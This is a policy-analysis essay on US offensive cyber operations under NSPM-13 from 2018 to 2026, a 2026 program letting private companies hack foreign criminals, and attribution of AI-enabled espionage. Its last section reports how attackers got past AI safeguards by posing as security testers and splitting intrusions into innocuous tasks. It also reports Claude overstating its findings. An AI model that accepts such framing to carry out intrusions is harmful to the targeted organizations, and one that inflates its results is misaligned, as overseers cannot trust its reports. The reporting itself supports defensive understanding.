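Experiments suggest that cyberattacks do not easily lead the public to demand military action. In research published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about imaginary attacks on the United States that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force when the damage came from a cyberattack than when it came from conventional or nuclear weapons.

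The finding fits the modest reaction to NotPetya, but it is only indirect evidence about the new rules. Respondents were judging hypothetical attacks, and many were considering retaliating with airstrikes or worse. The 2018 rules mainly made it easier to conduct secret operations below that level, such as deleting files from a hacker's server. People who would oppose bombing Russia over a cyberattack may not object to these operations, and most would never hear about them.

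### The verdict on the attribution

The attribution was not the main cause of any of the four changes of 2018, and it almost certainly played no part in the vision paper. Without it, Congress would very probably still have classified cyber operations as traditional military activities and authorized action against Russia. NSPM-13's history is secret, so the attribution's effect on it is less certain. The known complaints about PPD-20 are enough to explain NSPM-13, but a declassified memorandum that cited the attribution as a reason to hurry would change that judgment.

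The attribution probably sped up the new rules slightly. It added to the evidence against Russia during the six months when Congress was writing the law, and it may have made some officials less willing to defend the slow process. No public document shows that anyone changed a vote, a deadline or a clause because of it. The attack may have had more influence than the announcement, since officials knew about the damage in 2017 and many already suspected Russia.

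The evidence is strongest that the attribution helped justify the new rules, though its role here was also minor. Bolton could cite NotPetya as a known act of a hostile state only because the government had said so in public. The attribution led much more directly to sanctions and joint diplomacy than to new military powers. It is harder to tell whether it mattered that governments blamed a military in particular. The obvious comparison is SolarWinds, a 2020 intrusion that the United States blamed on Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, but it is of limited use because Cyber Command already had its new authority by then.

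## How the authority was used and checked, 2018 to 2026

Cyber Command began using its new authority within weeks. By election day in November 2018, less than three months after President Trump replaced PPD-20, it had cut a Russian propaganda company off the internet. According to officials and press reports, it has since attacked Iranian military computers, interfered with a criminal network of hijacked machines and placed code in Russia's power grid. There is little public evidence that these operations reduced attacks on the United States. Congress and the Biden administration won the right to know more about operations, but neither is known to have taken decisions away from the defense secretary.

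In April 2019 a senior defense official, defending the new policy, told reporters that he could count the operations conducted under the old process, over eight to ten years, on "less than two fingers". That count must leave out the campaign against the Islamic State, so it probably covers only operations outside war zones. He said the command had conducted "many more" since August 2018, though C4ISRNET reported that nobody would give a number. He added that disruptive operations did not necessarily happen every day, and that much of the work was collecting information and preparing.

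### The 2018 midterm elections

Four days before the vote, the Center for Public Integrity (2018) reported that the Pentagon had prepared a cyberattack on Russia in case it interfered. Officials said NSPM-13 was designed to let the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence approve such retaliation without other departments' agreement, and sometimes without the White House.

The operation that became public was more modest. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had blocked internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg company behind the fake social media accounts of 2016. The blackout covered election day in November 2018 and roughly the day after, when false stories about the count could have done the most harm. Earlier that autumn, the command had sent messages to individual Russian operatives to show it knew who they were.

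This operation fits section 1642 of the 2018 defense act better than any other known operation does, because the section names Russia and covers attempts to influence American elections. C4ISRNET reported that the section, NSPM-13 and the new status of cyber operations as traditional military activities together gave the command unprecedented freedom during the midterms. But Trump said in a 2020 interview that he had approved the attack himself. The best-known early operation is therefore a doubtful example of delegation, though he may have approved a general plan and left the details to the Pentagon.

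American officials told the *Post* that the company's employees had complained to their IT staff about the outage. A Russian news outlet linked to the company acknowledged some damaged equipment but called the attack a failure. Both sides had reasons to describe the attack as they did, but their accounts are compatible. The attack inconvenienced the company for a day or two but did not put it out of business.

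### Russia's power grid and Iran's military computers

On 15 June 2019, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in the systems that run Russia's electric grid. Such code does nothing until someone activates it. It would let a president cause a blackout in a war, and it might discourage Russia from using its own hackers' access to American power companies.

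According to the newspaper, the operation appeared to rest on section 1632, under which the defense secretary can authorize clandestine operations. Two officials believed nobody had briefed Trump in detail. Others described a reluctance to give him details, in case he canceled the operation or mentioned it to foreign officials. Trump said the story was untrue.

If the report was right, this is the clearest public case of the military using its authority without the president's close attention. It also shows a gap in NSPM-13's reported limits, which depend on how much harm an operation does. Placing code in a power station does no damage by itself, so it can stay below the threshold even though the blackout it makes possible would be far above it.

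No public evidence confirms that the code was there or shows that it changed Russia's behavior. The GRU's hackers caused another power cut in Ukraine in October 2022, but an American threat of this kind would presumably have protected only American power companies.

The decision on Iran clearly went to the president. On 20 June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off an airstrike but approved a cyberattack, according to several news organizations. The *Post* reported that the cyberattack disabled computers the Revolutionary Guards used to control missile launches. In August the *Times* described another target, a database the Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and reported that Iran was still trying to restore it.

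The government has not published a legal justification. Iran is one of the four countries in section 1642, but a president who personally approves an operation does not need to delegate the authority for it. The Justice Department's view of his constitutional powers would probably have covered an attack of this size.

Iran's telecommunications minister said no American attack had succeeded. American officials told the *Times* that this one had reduced Iran's ability to attack tankers covertly, at least for a while, although Iran openly seized a British-flagged tanker that July. Some officials also doubted that the result was worth the intelligence the United States lost when Iran discovered its access and cut it off.

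### TrickBot and other criminal networks

TrickBot was a network of at least a million hijacked computers, run by Russian-speaking criminals who sold access to ransomware gangs. On 22 September 2020 someone sent the infected machines a false instruction to take their orders from an address that led nowhere. In October *The Washington Post*, citing four officials, identified the sender as Cyber Command. The officials worried that ransomware could lock up voter registration systems or delay results in that year's presidential election.

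The legal basis for attacking TrickBot is less obvious than for attacking the Internet Research Agency. Section 1642 then applied only to campaigns by four governments, and no official had said publicly that any of them directed the gang. The command probably relied on section 1632 and an order or delegation from the president. The name of the person who approved the operation is not public. Microsoft, which attacked the same network that October, asked a federal judge in Virginia for permission to disable servers, and its complaint is public.

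The two efforts overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much damage Cyber Command did. Microsoft said that by 20 October it had eliminated 94% of the network's critical servers. Yet on 28 October, federal agencies warned hospitals of an imminent ransomware threat involving TrickBot. The officials who spoke to the *Post* had not expected to destroy the network permanently. If the aim was to keep the criminals busy until the election, the operation may have succeeded, since ransomware did not seriously disrupt the vote.

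Cyber Command continued to attack criminals. In November 2021 General Paul Nakasone disclosed a surge of operations against ransomware, according to The National Interest's *More Oversight Won’t Slow Down America’s Fight Against Ransomware*. The command had gained its new powers mainly through arguments about hostile states, but within three years it was also using its forces against gangs that had once been the FBI's concern.

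### Teams on allied networks

Cyber Command also sends specialists abroad to search for intruders on other countries' networks, which it calls hunting forward. The host government invites them, so these missions do not violate its sovereignty. Britain now does the same, according to The Record's *British Army general says UK now conducting ‘hunt forward’ operations*.

General Timothy Haugh told C4ISRNET that before the first missions in 2018, the command's teams could work only on the Pentagon's own networks. Haugh, who then led the teams and later the whole command, said they had worked closely with the State Department and European Command. He claimed the missions made the ally more secure and provided new information about the attackers.

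Hunting forward has produced the most visible results of the defend-forward program. The command told Congress that its teams deployed 22 times to 17 countries in 2023, and that the missions led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples. Security companies can use a published sample to protect their customers, and the attacker has to write something new. But searching a network for malware by invitation is ordinary defensive work, and its success is little evidence of the value of breaking into foreign servers.

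### Whether defending forward reduced attacks

No published study separates the effect of defending forward from the effects of other events after 2018. Nobody can count the attacks that a successful operation prevents, and the government keeps its own assessments secret. Researchers also have no comparison group, because the United States changed its policy toward all its adversaries at once.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett make the fullest case in favor in their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). By their standard, an operation succeeds if it uses up adversaries' time and effort, as those against the Internet Research Agency and TrickBot did for a while. But they expect adversaries to keep attacking whatever happens, so their theory is hard to disprove with attack figures. Two of the three also devised the approach they are defending.

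The evidence from elections is more concrete. Nakasone told Congress in 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 vote. That March, the intelligence agencies reported that they had not seen Russia make persistent attempts to break into election systems like those it made in 2016. They also concluded that President Putin had authorized a propaganda campaign against Joe Biden. Cyber Command may have contributed to the drop in intrusions, but election officials had also strengthened their systems since 2016, and Russia may have thought propaganda more worthwhile.

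*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. It found that attacks rarely won concessions. They did not usually provoke further attacks, but they did not deter them either. The data end before the United States began defending forward, so the study tests the general idea of controlling rivals through hacking, not the 2018 policy. Still, the policy's supporters need to explain why American operations after 2018 would have done better.

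Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, proposed in a 2019 article on persistent engagement that the government decide in advance which measurements would count as evidence that the policy was failing. If attacks became more frequent or more dangerous, officials would have reason to reconsider it. The government has not published any such test.

The later record is discouraging by Healey's measure. In 2020 a private security firm, not Cyber Command, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion into American government networks. In 2025 the acting head of Cyber Command, Lieutenant General William Hartman, listed China's "persistent access" to critical infrastructure among his main concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service. China was positioning itself to attack in a crisis, the kind of activity that defending forward was supposed to stop at its source.

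The escalation that the policy's critics feared has not happened either. Erica and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), found that cyber operations had rarely led to serious escalation between states. None of the operations described above started a larger conflict, not even the one against Iran during a military crisis. This suggests that the risk of escalation from small operations is tolerable, but it does not show that the operations work. It is also less reassuring about code that has been placed in a power grid but not activated.

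Britain has had much the same argument. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands its military cyber forces, answered "Absolutely" when Sky News asked whether the National Cyber Force was conducting offensive operations. Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* reported this as confirmation of attacks on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. In the quoted remarks, he described the four countries as threats and said there would be "a cost" to their operations, but he did not identify the targets of any British operations.

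His statement revealed little that was new, because GCHQ had disclosed in April 2023 that the force operated daily (Dearden, 2023, *UK spies waging cyber attacks to ‘weaken adversaries’ including Russia and Iran*). Its director repeated the point when King Charles opened the force's headquarters on 16 November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*). Healey told Newsweek that if governments were speaking openly to intimidate these countries, it had long been clear that this did not work. He thought displays of American skill had encouraged them to catch up.

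### What Congress could see

The defense secretary had to tell the defense committees about sensitive operations within 48 hours, but for more than a year the committees had not seen the rules under which he approved those operations. Lawmakers could therefore question whether an operation was wise, but could not check whether it stayed within the limits the president had set.

The chairman and the senior Republican of the House Armed Services Committee, along with two subcommittee leaders, asked Trump for NSPM-13 in a February 2019 letter. After months without an answer, Congress wrote the demand into the annual defense act, which Trump signed that December. Representative Jim Langevin, one of the four signers of the letter, said the administration had taken over 17 months to provide the documents, MeriTalk reported. After reading the memorandum, which the public cannot see, he said he was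 "more confident that the necessary checks are in place".

The same law requires a written report by 1 March each year on every named cyber operation of the previous calendar year. Langevin wanted measures of success "beyond simply the number of operations conducted", which suggests the Pentagon was giving Congress little evidence in early 2020 that the operations worked.

In December 2022, Congress also ordered an annual briefing on how Cyber Command and the NSA work together, and an unclassified report every two years, until the 2032 elections, on what the command does to protect voting. The election report is a rare exception to the secrecy of most notices. President Biden signed the law but objected that some provisions raised "constitutional concerns", including one on giving Congress information about planned or ongoing counterintelligence operations, according to The Record.

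None of these rules gives Congress a vote on an operation. The committees can hold up money, question nominees or rewrite the statute, but since 2018 they have mainly used these powers to widen the authority and ask for more reports.

### The Biden administration's review

In March 2022 CyberScoop reported that the White House had begun a review of NSPM-13. The main dispute was over whether to warn a neutral country before Cyber Command disabled a server there. The State Department wanted a larger say in that decision.

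Reports on the review also clarified how NSPM-13 had worked since 2018. The Pentagon usually briefed the State Department and the White House at the start of an operation, but CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* calls this briefing "pro forma". If the State Department objected, the Pentagon could go ahead without explaining itself and without the White House knowing, according to a *Washington Post* story quoted in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022). Under PPD-20, the same objection could have gone up to a committee of cabinet members.

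Former Pentagon officials wanted to leave the arrangement alone. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's top lawyer until 2019, objected to sending individual cases to the White House's National Security Council, because delegation was meant to avoid that. He did not oppose notifying other countries in principle. Nakasone told Congress that significant changes could affect the command's work. Defense One (2022) reported that Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, who led a congressional commission on cyber policy, wrote to Biden on 4 April asking him not to change the Pentagon's authority over urgent operations.

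Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, thought that speed had displaced other considerations. A country might feel that the United States had violated its sovereignty, and other governments could claim the right to do the same. He proposed matching the review to the risk, so that more senior officials from more departments would examine the more destructive or diplomatically sensitive operations. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, added that some allies, especially France, did not understand what limits the United States observed.

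Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. He wrote that most cyber operations are too minor to need the president, but a few could have strategic consequences, and he wanted the government to say publicly which kinds belonged in each group. For example, anything that might affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons should go to the president, but interference with a satellite need not unless it affected that control. This is a better test than counting the departments involved because it depends on what could go wrong. It would also have resolved some of the uncertainty about prepared attacks if the government had defined a category for code in power grids.

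The White House chose a smaller change. According to the *Post* story, the Pentagon would now have to keep the White House and the State Department informed of Cyber Command's reasons for proceeding. CyberScoop's sources said both departments felt they had won something. The agreement was still awaiting Biden's signature when CyberScoop reported on it, and in July a White House official described the review as unfinished. The Congressional Research Service states only that the policy was "reportedly refined in 2022", and the revised text is secret.

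On this evidence, the defense secretary could still make the decision but could no longer overrule the State Department without the White House knowing. An official who has to explain a decision to the White House may drop a weak case, and a White House that knows about a dispute can intervene before the operation starts. But the State Department did not get a veto, and the public reports do not mention any type of operation for which the decision went back to the president.

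Other decisions during Biden's presidency expanded the military's role. The Pentagon's 2022 cyber strategy kept the policy of defending forward, according to the Congressional Research Service. That December, Congress extended section 1642 beyond the four named countries. The 2023 national strategy authorized defense, intelligence and law enforcement agencies to hack criminals and foreign governments to prevent or respond to attacks, according to HSToday. By then, presidents from both parties had endorsed the approach Cyber Command proposed in March 2018.

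### From a reported pause to the Venezuela operation

The defense secretary can also stop operations. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth reportedly ordered Cyber Command to pause offensive operations against Russia for one day, though the Pentagon reportedly denied that he had. Three months later, the Congressional Research Service could not establish from public information whether the order existed. It suggested that Congress might want to find out, and to learn how any such order affected NSPM-13.

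A one-day pause would have left the authority in place, but it would have shown how much depends on the secretary's judgment. Delegation makes it easier for him to act against Russia and just as easy to hold back, and neither decision has to be made public.

Trump's second administration soon wanted more offensive cyber activity. In December 2025, four people familiar with the plans said the administration would re-examine NSPM-13 as part of a new cyber strategy, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). Part of the strategy would concern "preemptive erosion" of adversaries' hacking. Any revision of NSPM-13 would probably be as secret as the original.

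The White House released its cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. The seven-page document lists six priorities, the first of which is to shape adversaries' behavior, and promises to "unleash" private companies by giving them incentives to disrupt hostile networks (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026)). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the six priorities mirrors earlier government policy.

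Just Security argued that the strategy needed a detailed plan giving agencies tasks and deadlines, like those that followed the 2018 and 2023 strategies. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, wrote that the administration's own actions had undermined most of its goals, with one exception, and asked whether aggressive offense could make up for "lukewarm" defense. NotPetya is a reason to doubt that it could, since offense would have helped only if it had stopped the attackers before they released the malware.

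In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the power failed in Caracas during the raid. Trump and others attributed the blackout to a cyberattack. Experts told CyberScoop that hackers might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages on their own (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026). Without technical evidence, the claim that Cyber Command caused the blackout remains unproven.

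Even if it did, the raid would be weak evidence about delegated authority, because Trump had ordered a military operation. Cyberattacks that are part of such an operation do not depend on the special rules for secret action in peacetime.

Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, described a shift toward such uses at a conference on 22 September 2026. She said that cyber operations were no longer only a way to counter other hackers but "an integrated tool of cyber warfare", and traced the change to the authority the military gained in 2018. She added that commanders' demand for operations now "far exceeds the supply we have".

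In 2018 Cyber Command's leaders complained that they could not get permission. Sutton complained instead about capacity, which suggests that approval is no longer the main obstacle. Like the unnamed official of 2019, she had an interest in making her claim, since her stated priority was to build more capabilities. But if she is right, a shortage of people and tools has become one of the more effective limits on how often the United States attacks foreign networks, and relieving it will lead to more operations without any change in the law.

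### Companies that hack for Justice and Homeland Security

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that gave the government another way to conduct cyber operations outside the military. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a program in which private American companies can break into the computers of foreign criminal groups for the government, either to spy on the groups or to disrupt and destroy their systems and data. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the program through the existing National Coordination Center.

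To propose an operation, a company collects information about a criminal group, perhaps from a bank or city government with which it has a commercial agreement, and sends the center a plan. The two directors consult each other and check the plan against the program's procedures, which include avoiding conflicts with military, diplomatic and intelligence work. If they agree, they send the company written approval and instructions, and the company acts under government supervision. If it finds that it has hit an American or a computer in the United States by mistake, it must stop and report the error immediately.

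Companies must pass vetting before they join and a review at least once a year. The two departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. These rules distinguish the program from "hacking back", in which victims retaliate on their own authority. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) agrees that the memorandum does not permit hacking back, and compares the approval process to NSPM-13's.

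| | Military operations under NSPM-13 | Company operations under the August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The defense secretary, within limits the president sets | The Justice and Homeland Security directors, in writing, for each operation |
| Who acts | Mainly Cyber Command | Vetted American companies, under government control |
| What needs higher approval | Reportedly, a use of force, death, destruction or significant economic harm | Likely death or serious injury, or a use of force or armed attack |
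| Regular reports | Defense committees of Congress | Two White House officials, once a year |

The civilian program controls individual operations more tightly but limits their consequences less strictly. An attack that ruined a foreign company's computers and caused it heavy financial losses would not automatically be referred to anyone above the two directors if it was unlikely to hurt anyone and did not amount to a use of force. The public text does not specify who can approve operations beyond that limit, although a classified annex may.

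The memorandum also gives the program a different legal basis by placing it within law enforcement. Unlike Cyber Command, the program is therefore explicitly exempt from the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department already had experience disrupting foreign hackers. In 2022, with a court's permission, the FBI removed malware from devices that Sandworm, the GRU unit blamed for NotPetya, was using to control a network of infected machines.

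Companies in the program may attack only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. A gang that does occasional jobs for the GRU would qualify as a target, since the GRU does not wholly direct it. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group meets the condition unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Uncertainty about a state's role therefore makes an operation easier to approve, whereas under section 1642 the government has to find a state responsible before it can use the authority.

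That arrangement could cause trouble. According to Coker's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), Nick Carr, who has led Microsoft's intelligence work on cybercrime, warned that few organizations can reliably identify the culprits in criminal cases. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent researcher, worried that companies might damage systems linked to a state and start a conflict between governments. A company that proposes targets and is paid to attack them may also be tempted to overstate its evidence. The written approval is meant to catch such mistakes, but it can do so only if the two departments have enough skilled people to question the companies' claims.

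*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argued that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". The operating procedures were due by 11 October 2026. The directors' first report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director is due by 8 February 2027. The public text requires no report to Congress, so lawmakers may again have to pass a law to learn how the executive branch is using an authority it created for itself.

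## AI-enabled attacks of 2025 and 2026 and who was blamed for them

Since late 2025, AI systems have carried out large parts of several break-ins that companies or officials traced abroad. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for one and linked another to Russian espionage. Taiwan confirmed a third but named no culprit. All three were spying operations, and none did damage like NotPetya's.

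Published accounts of these attacks describe no joint accusation by governments against a foreign military. These attacks are prominent cases rather than a complete list, so such an accusation may exist elsewhere. Two cases come close, but in one the accuser was a company, Google, which named Russian military hackers. In the other, the United States named the Chinese army only as a customer of a contractor that used conventional hacking tools.

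| Case | Who made the accusation | Whom they blamed | Time until publication | Military named | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying through Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About two months after detection | No | Anthropic, which also told the authorities |
| Intrusion in Taiwan, July 2026 | No official accusation | An unnamed "overseas source" | About six weeks after the attack | No | Taiwan's digital ministry and cybersecurity institute |
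| QScan and QTRouter, 2018 to 2026 (conventional hacking) | US Justice Department and FBI | A Chinese contractor | About eight years after the investigation began | As a customer | FBI and prosecutors, with a court's permission |
| Spying on Ukraine and Europe, 2026 | Anthropic | A Russian-aligned group | Up to nine months after Anthropic stopped it | No | Anthropic, which shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate |

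### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful succeeded. The attackers built a system that divided a break-in into small tasks and used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software, to carry them out. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

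Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or moving from scouting to attacking. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the summary published with the report, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They also had to check the model's results, because Claude sometimes reported having passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

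Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It did not name an agency or a military, and it published no evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. It described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and suggested that the attackers passed their access on to other teams. Both details are consistent with a state operation, but neither is specific to China. Anthropic described in detail how the attackers used Claude, but readers had to take the accusation on trust, as they had with much of the case against Russia in 2018.

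*China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes the campaign as an apparent experiment in how AI could support China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. If this is correct, the attackers were not working for the army.

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, warned victims and coordinated with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity, whereas Britain and the United States took 233 days to blame Russia for NotPetya. But Anthropic did not have to agree on a date with allies, and private researchers had been quick in 2017 too. More importantly, the attackers depended on Anthropic's service, so it could cut them off without entering anyone else's network.

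Also in November, Google reported that hackers from Russia's military had used AI to produce malicious scripts for attacks on organizations in Ukraine, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). This is the closest match to the NotPetya accusation in who was blamed, but writing scripts is a much smaller role than Claude had.

### The intrusion into Taiwan's government

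On 23 June 2026, Euronews' *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (2026) reported a warning from the Five Eyes, whose members had described NotPetya's culprit in different terms. Governments can agree more easily on a warning about a future threat because they don't have to name a culprit.

Early the next month, hackers used a group of AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. Up to eight agents worked at once. Over four days, they mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. The operation also extended to the nuclear safety agency, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

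Most of these details come from Dream, an Israeli security company that found the attackers' online archive of nearly 1,400 files. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers built their system from two freely available agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. They got past the AI model's safeguards by describing the work as an authorized security test. The system could search vulnerability databases and published research for techniques suited to the government's computers, and it corrected its own mistakes.

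Dream published its findings on 12 August without naming the targeted government, but the *Financial Times* identified it as Taiwan's. The next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies from an "overseas source". The ministry said it had fully investigated the attack's sources, methods and effects, but it did not mention China (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

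The country's National Institute of Cyber Security had started issuing alerts on 20 July, 24 days before the statement. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) notes that the statement followed the newspaper's story, so the press coverage probably prompted it.

Taiwan is generally willing to accuse China of cyberattacks. In January its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure during 2025, and said some coincided with Chinese military drills. The ministry may have lacked proof about the July operation, or it may have known who was responsible and preferred not to say.

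Outside experts suspected China, partly because the attackers' internal documents were in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. They told CNN that whoever was behind the attack, "public or private", was probably linked to China, which is a much weaker claim than blaming the Chinese state. The script is weak evidence even of the attackers' nationality, because Singapore also uses it and anyone can tell an AI model to write in it.

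Accounts also differ on how much of the work people did. SecureWorld titled its article *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, but Dream used the phrase "near-autonomous" and wrote that building such a system took careful adjustment. The ministry described a mixture of manual operations and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable person still had to choose the victim and set the objective. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders have had little chance to determine how much people did.

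### A Chinese contractor with military customers

The most detailed official accusation concerns a conventional hacking case. On 26 August 2026 the FBI and federal prosecutors seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) accuses a group employed by a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, of creating and running them. It lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department among the group's victims.

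QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. QTRouter sent hackers' traffic through the infected devices, so attacks seemed to come from another country or even from near the victim. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group exploited devices in more than 130 countries. According to an FBI affidavit, the tools' main users were China's Ministry of State Security and its military, the People's Liberation Army.

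Investigators had been studying the group's infrastructure since 2018. They traced one of the first attacks they examined, a 2019 attempt to break into NASA, to locations and email addresses in China. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the group was still active in June 2026, when it scanned an American election system without success. Lee, who studies technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, writes that human engineers built this scanning system years before anyone thought of giving the job to AI agents.

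The army appears in this case as a customer, which might have ordered a particular break-in or only bought stolen data that the contractor already had. The FBI also said that the group had customers outside the Chinese government. The army's presence on the client list is therefore weaker evidence that it was responsible for any single attack than the 2020 indictment's claim that GRU officers wrote parts of NotPetya.

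Although the accusation involved a foreign military, law enforcement took the action that the government announced. A California court authorized the seizures, and FBI director Kash Patel credited the bureau's San Diego office, its cyber division and Justice Department partners. Both platforms had the seized domains written into their code and could not work without them. John Eisenberg, the Justice Department's head of national security, called the action "going on the offensive".

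The NSA contributed by issuing a technical advisory with the FBI. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts this network as the third supporting Chinese state espionage that the US government has disrupted since December 2023. A sister network of the first of the three has more than doubled in size since then. The owners of a disrupted network can still build another, a problem that Cyber Command faced with TrickBot and that court orders have not solved.

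### A Russian-aligned campaign against Ukraine

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described another espionage operation that had used Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies more than 20 targets, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included government ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and companies that make parts for military drones. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

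They also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, where they could try to infect the guests' phones and laptops. The attackers were particularly interested in guests connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described this technique in July, which gives that part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

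AI agents handled much of the routine work, including registering domains, sending deceptive emails and watching for victims who fell for them. Other agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. When a security company publishes a way to detect malware, attackers normally have to spend time replacing it. This group had automated the replacement, so exposing its tools would slow it down less.

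Anthropic based its attribution on one operator's use of Russian, the group's methods and targets, and public reporting about a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. It wrote that the evidence was "consistent with" Russian state espionage, which is more cautious than the "high confidence" of its 2025 accusation against China. Anthropic did not name a Russian agency, but Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

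Attributing this campaign to the SVR depends on both Anthropic's comparison and the US government's earlier judgment about Midnight Blizzard. If both are right, a civilian intelligence service was responsible, although many of the targets were military.

### What skill and code no longer reveal

The same report describes two undergraduates in the Chinese province of Hunan who used groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organizations and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in a single month (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). A few years ago, an investigator who found that much activity coming from China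 would have had good reason to suspect a state agency.

Anthropic concluded that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Google gave a similar warning that September, reported in Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organized AI systems to work together, and no longer for their technical skill.

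Both companies sell AI and know mainly about the misuse they detect, and Anthropic says it chose notable cases for its September report rather than typical ones. An attacker's skill may therefore still be a useful clue in ordinary cases. But accusing a government based on skill would be risky, because the careful planning and technical skill that the NCSC noted in NotPetya would now do less to rule out criminals and students.

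AI also makes it harder to connect one attack with another by comparing code, as researchers did with NotPetya. In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a spying group it calls SilkParasite, which had seven families of remote-control malware in several programming languages. As Uren explains, two of the families had the same overall design, though one was written in Go and the other in C++. Bitdefender suspected that the group had given the same written specification to an AI system twice. A researcher looking for reused code would probably have concluded that different programmers wrote them.

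Even so, Bitdefender connected the tools by recognizing their shared design. The group had also left behind test functions and placeholder encryption keys that suggested it had used AI. Bitdefender had medium confidence that SilkParasite had links to China. The choice of victims can also help investigators, because a spy service has to go after the information it wants. The group that spied on Ukraine could rewrite its malware often, but its interest in Ukrainian officials and military drones still pointed toward Russia.

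### Who holds the records

When attackers use a commercial AI service, the provider's records can show what they asked for, which steps a person approved and what the model did next. Researchers studying NotPetya had no comparable public records, so they had to infer the attackers' intentions from the finished malware.

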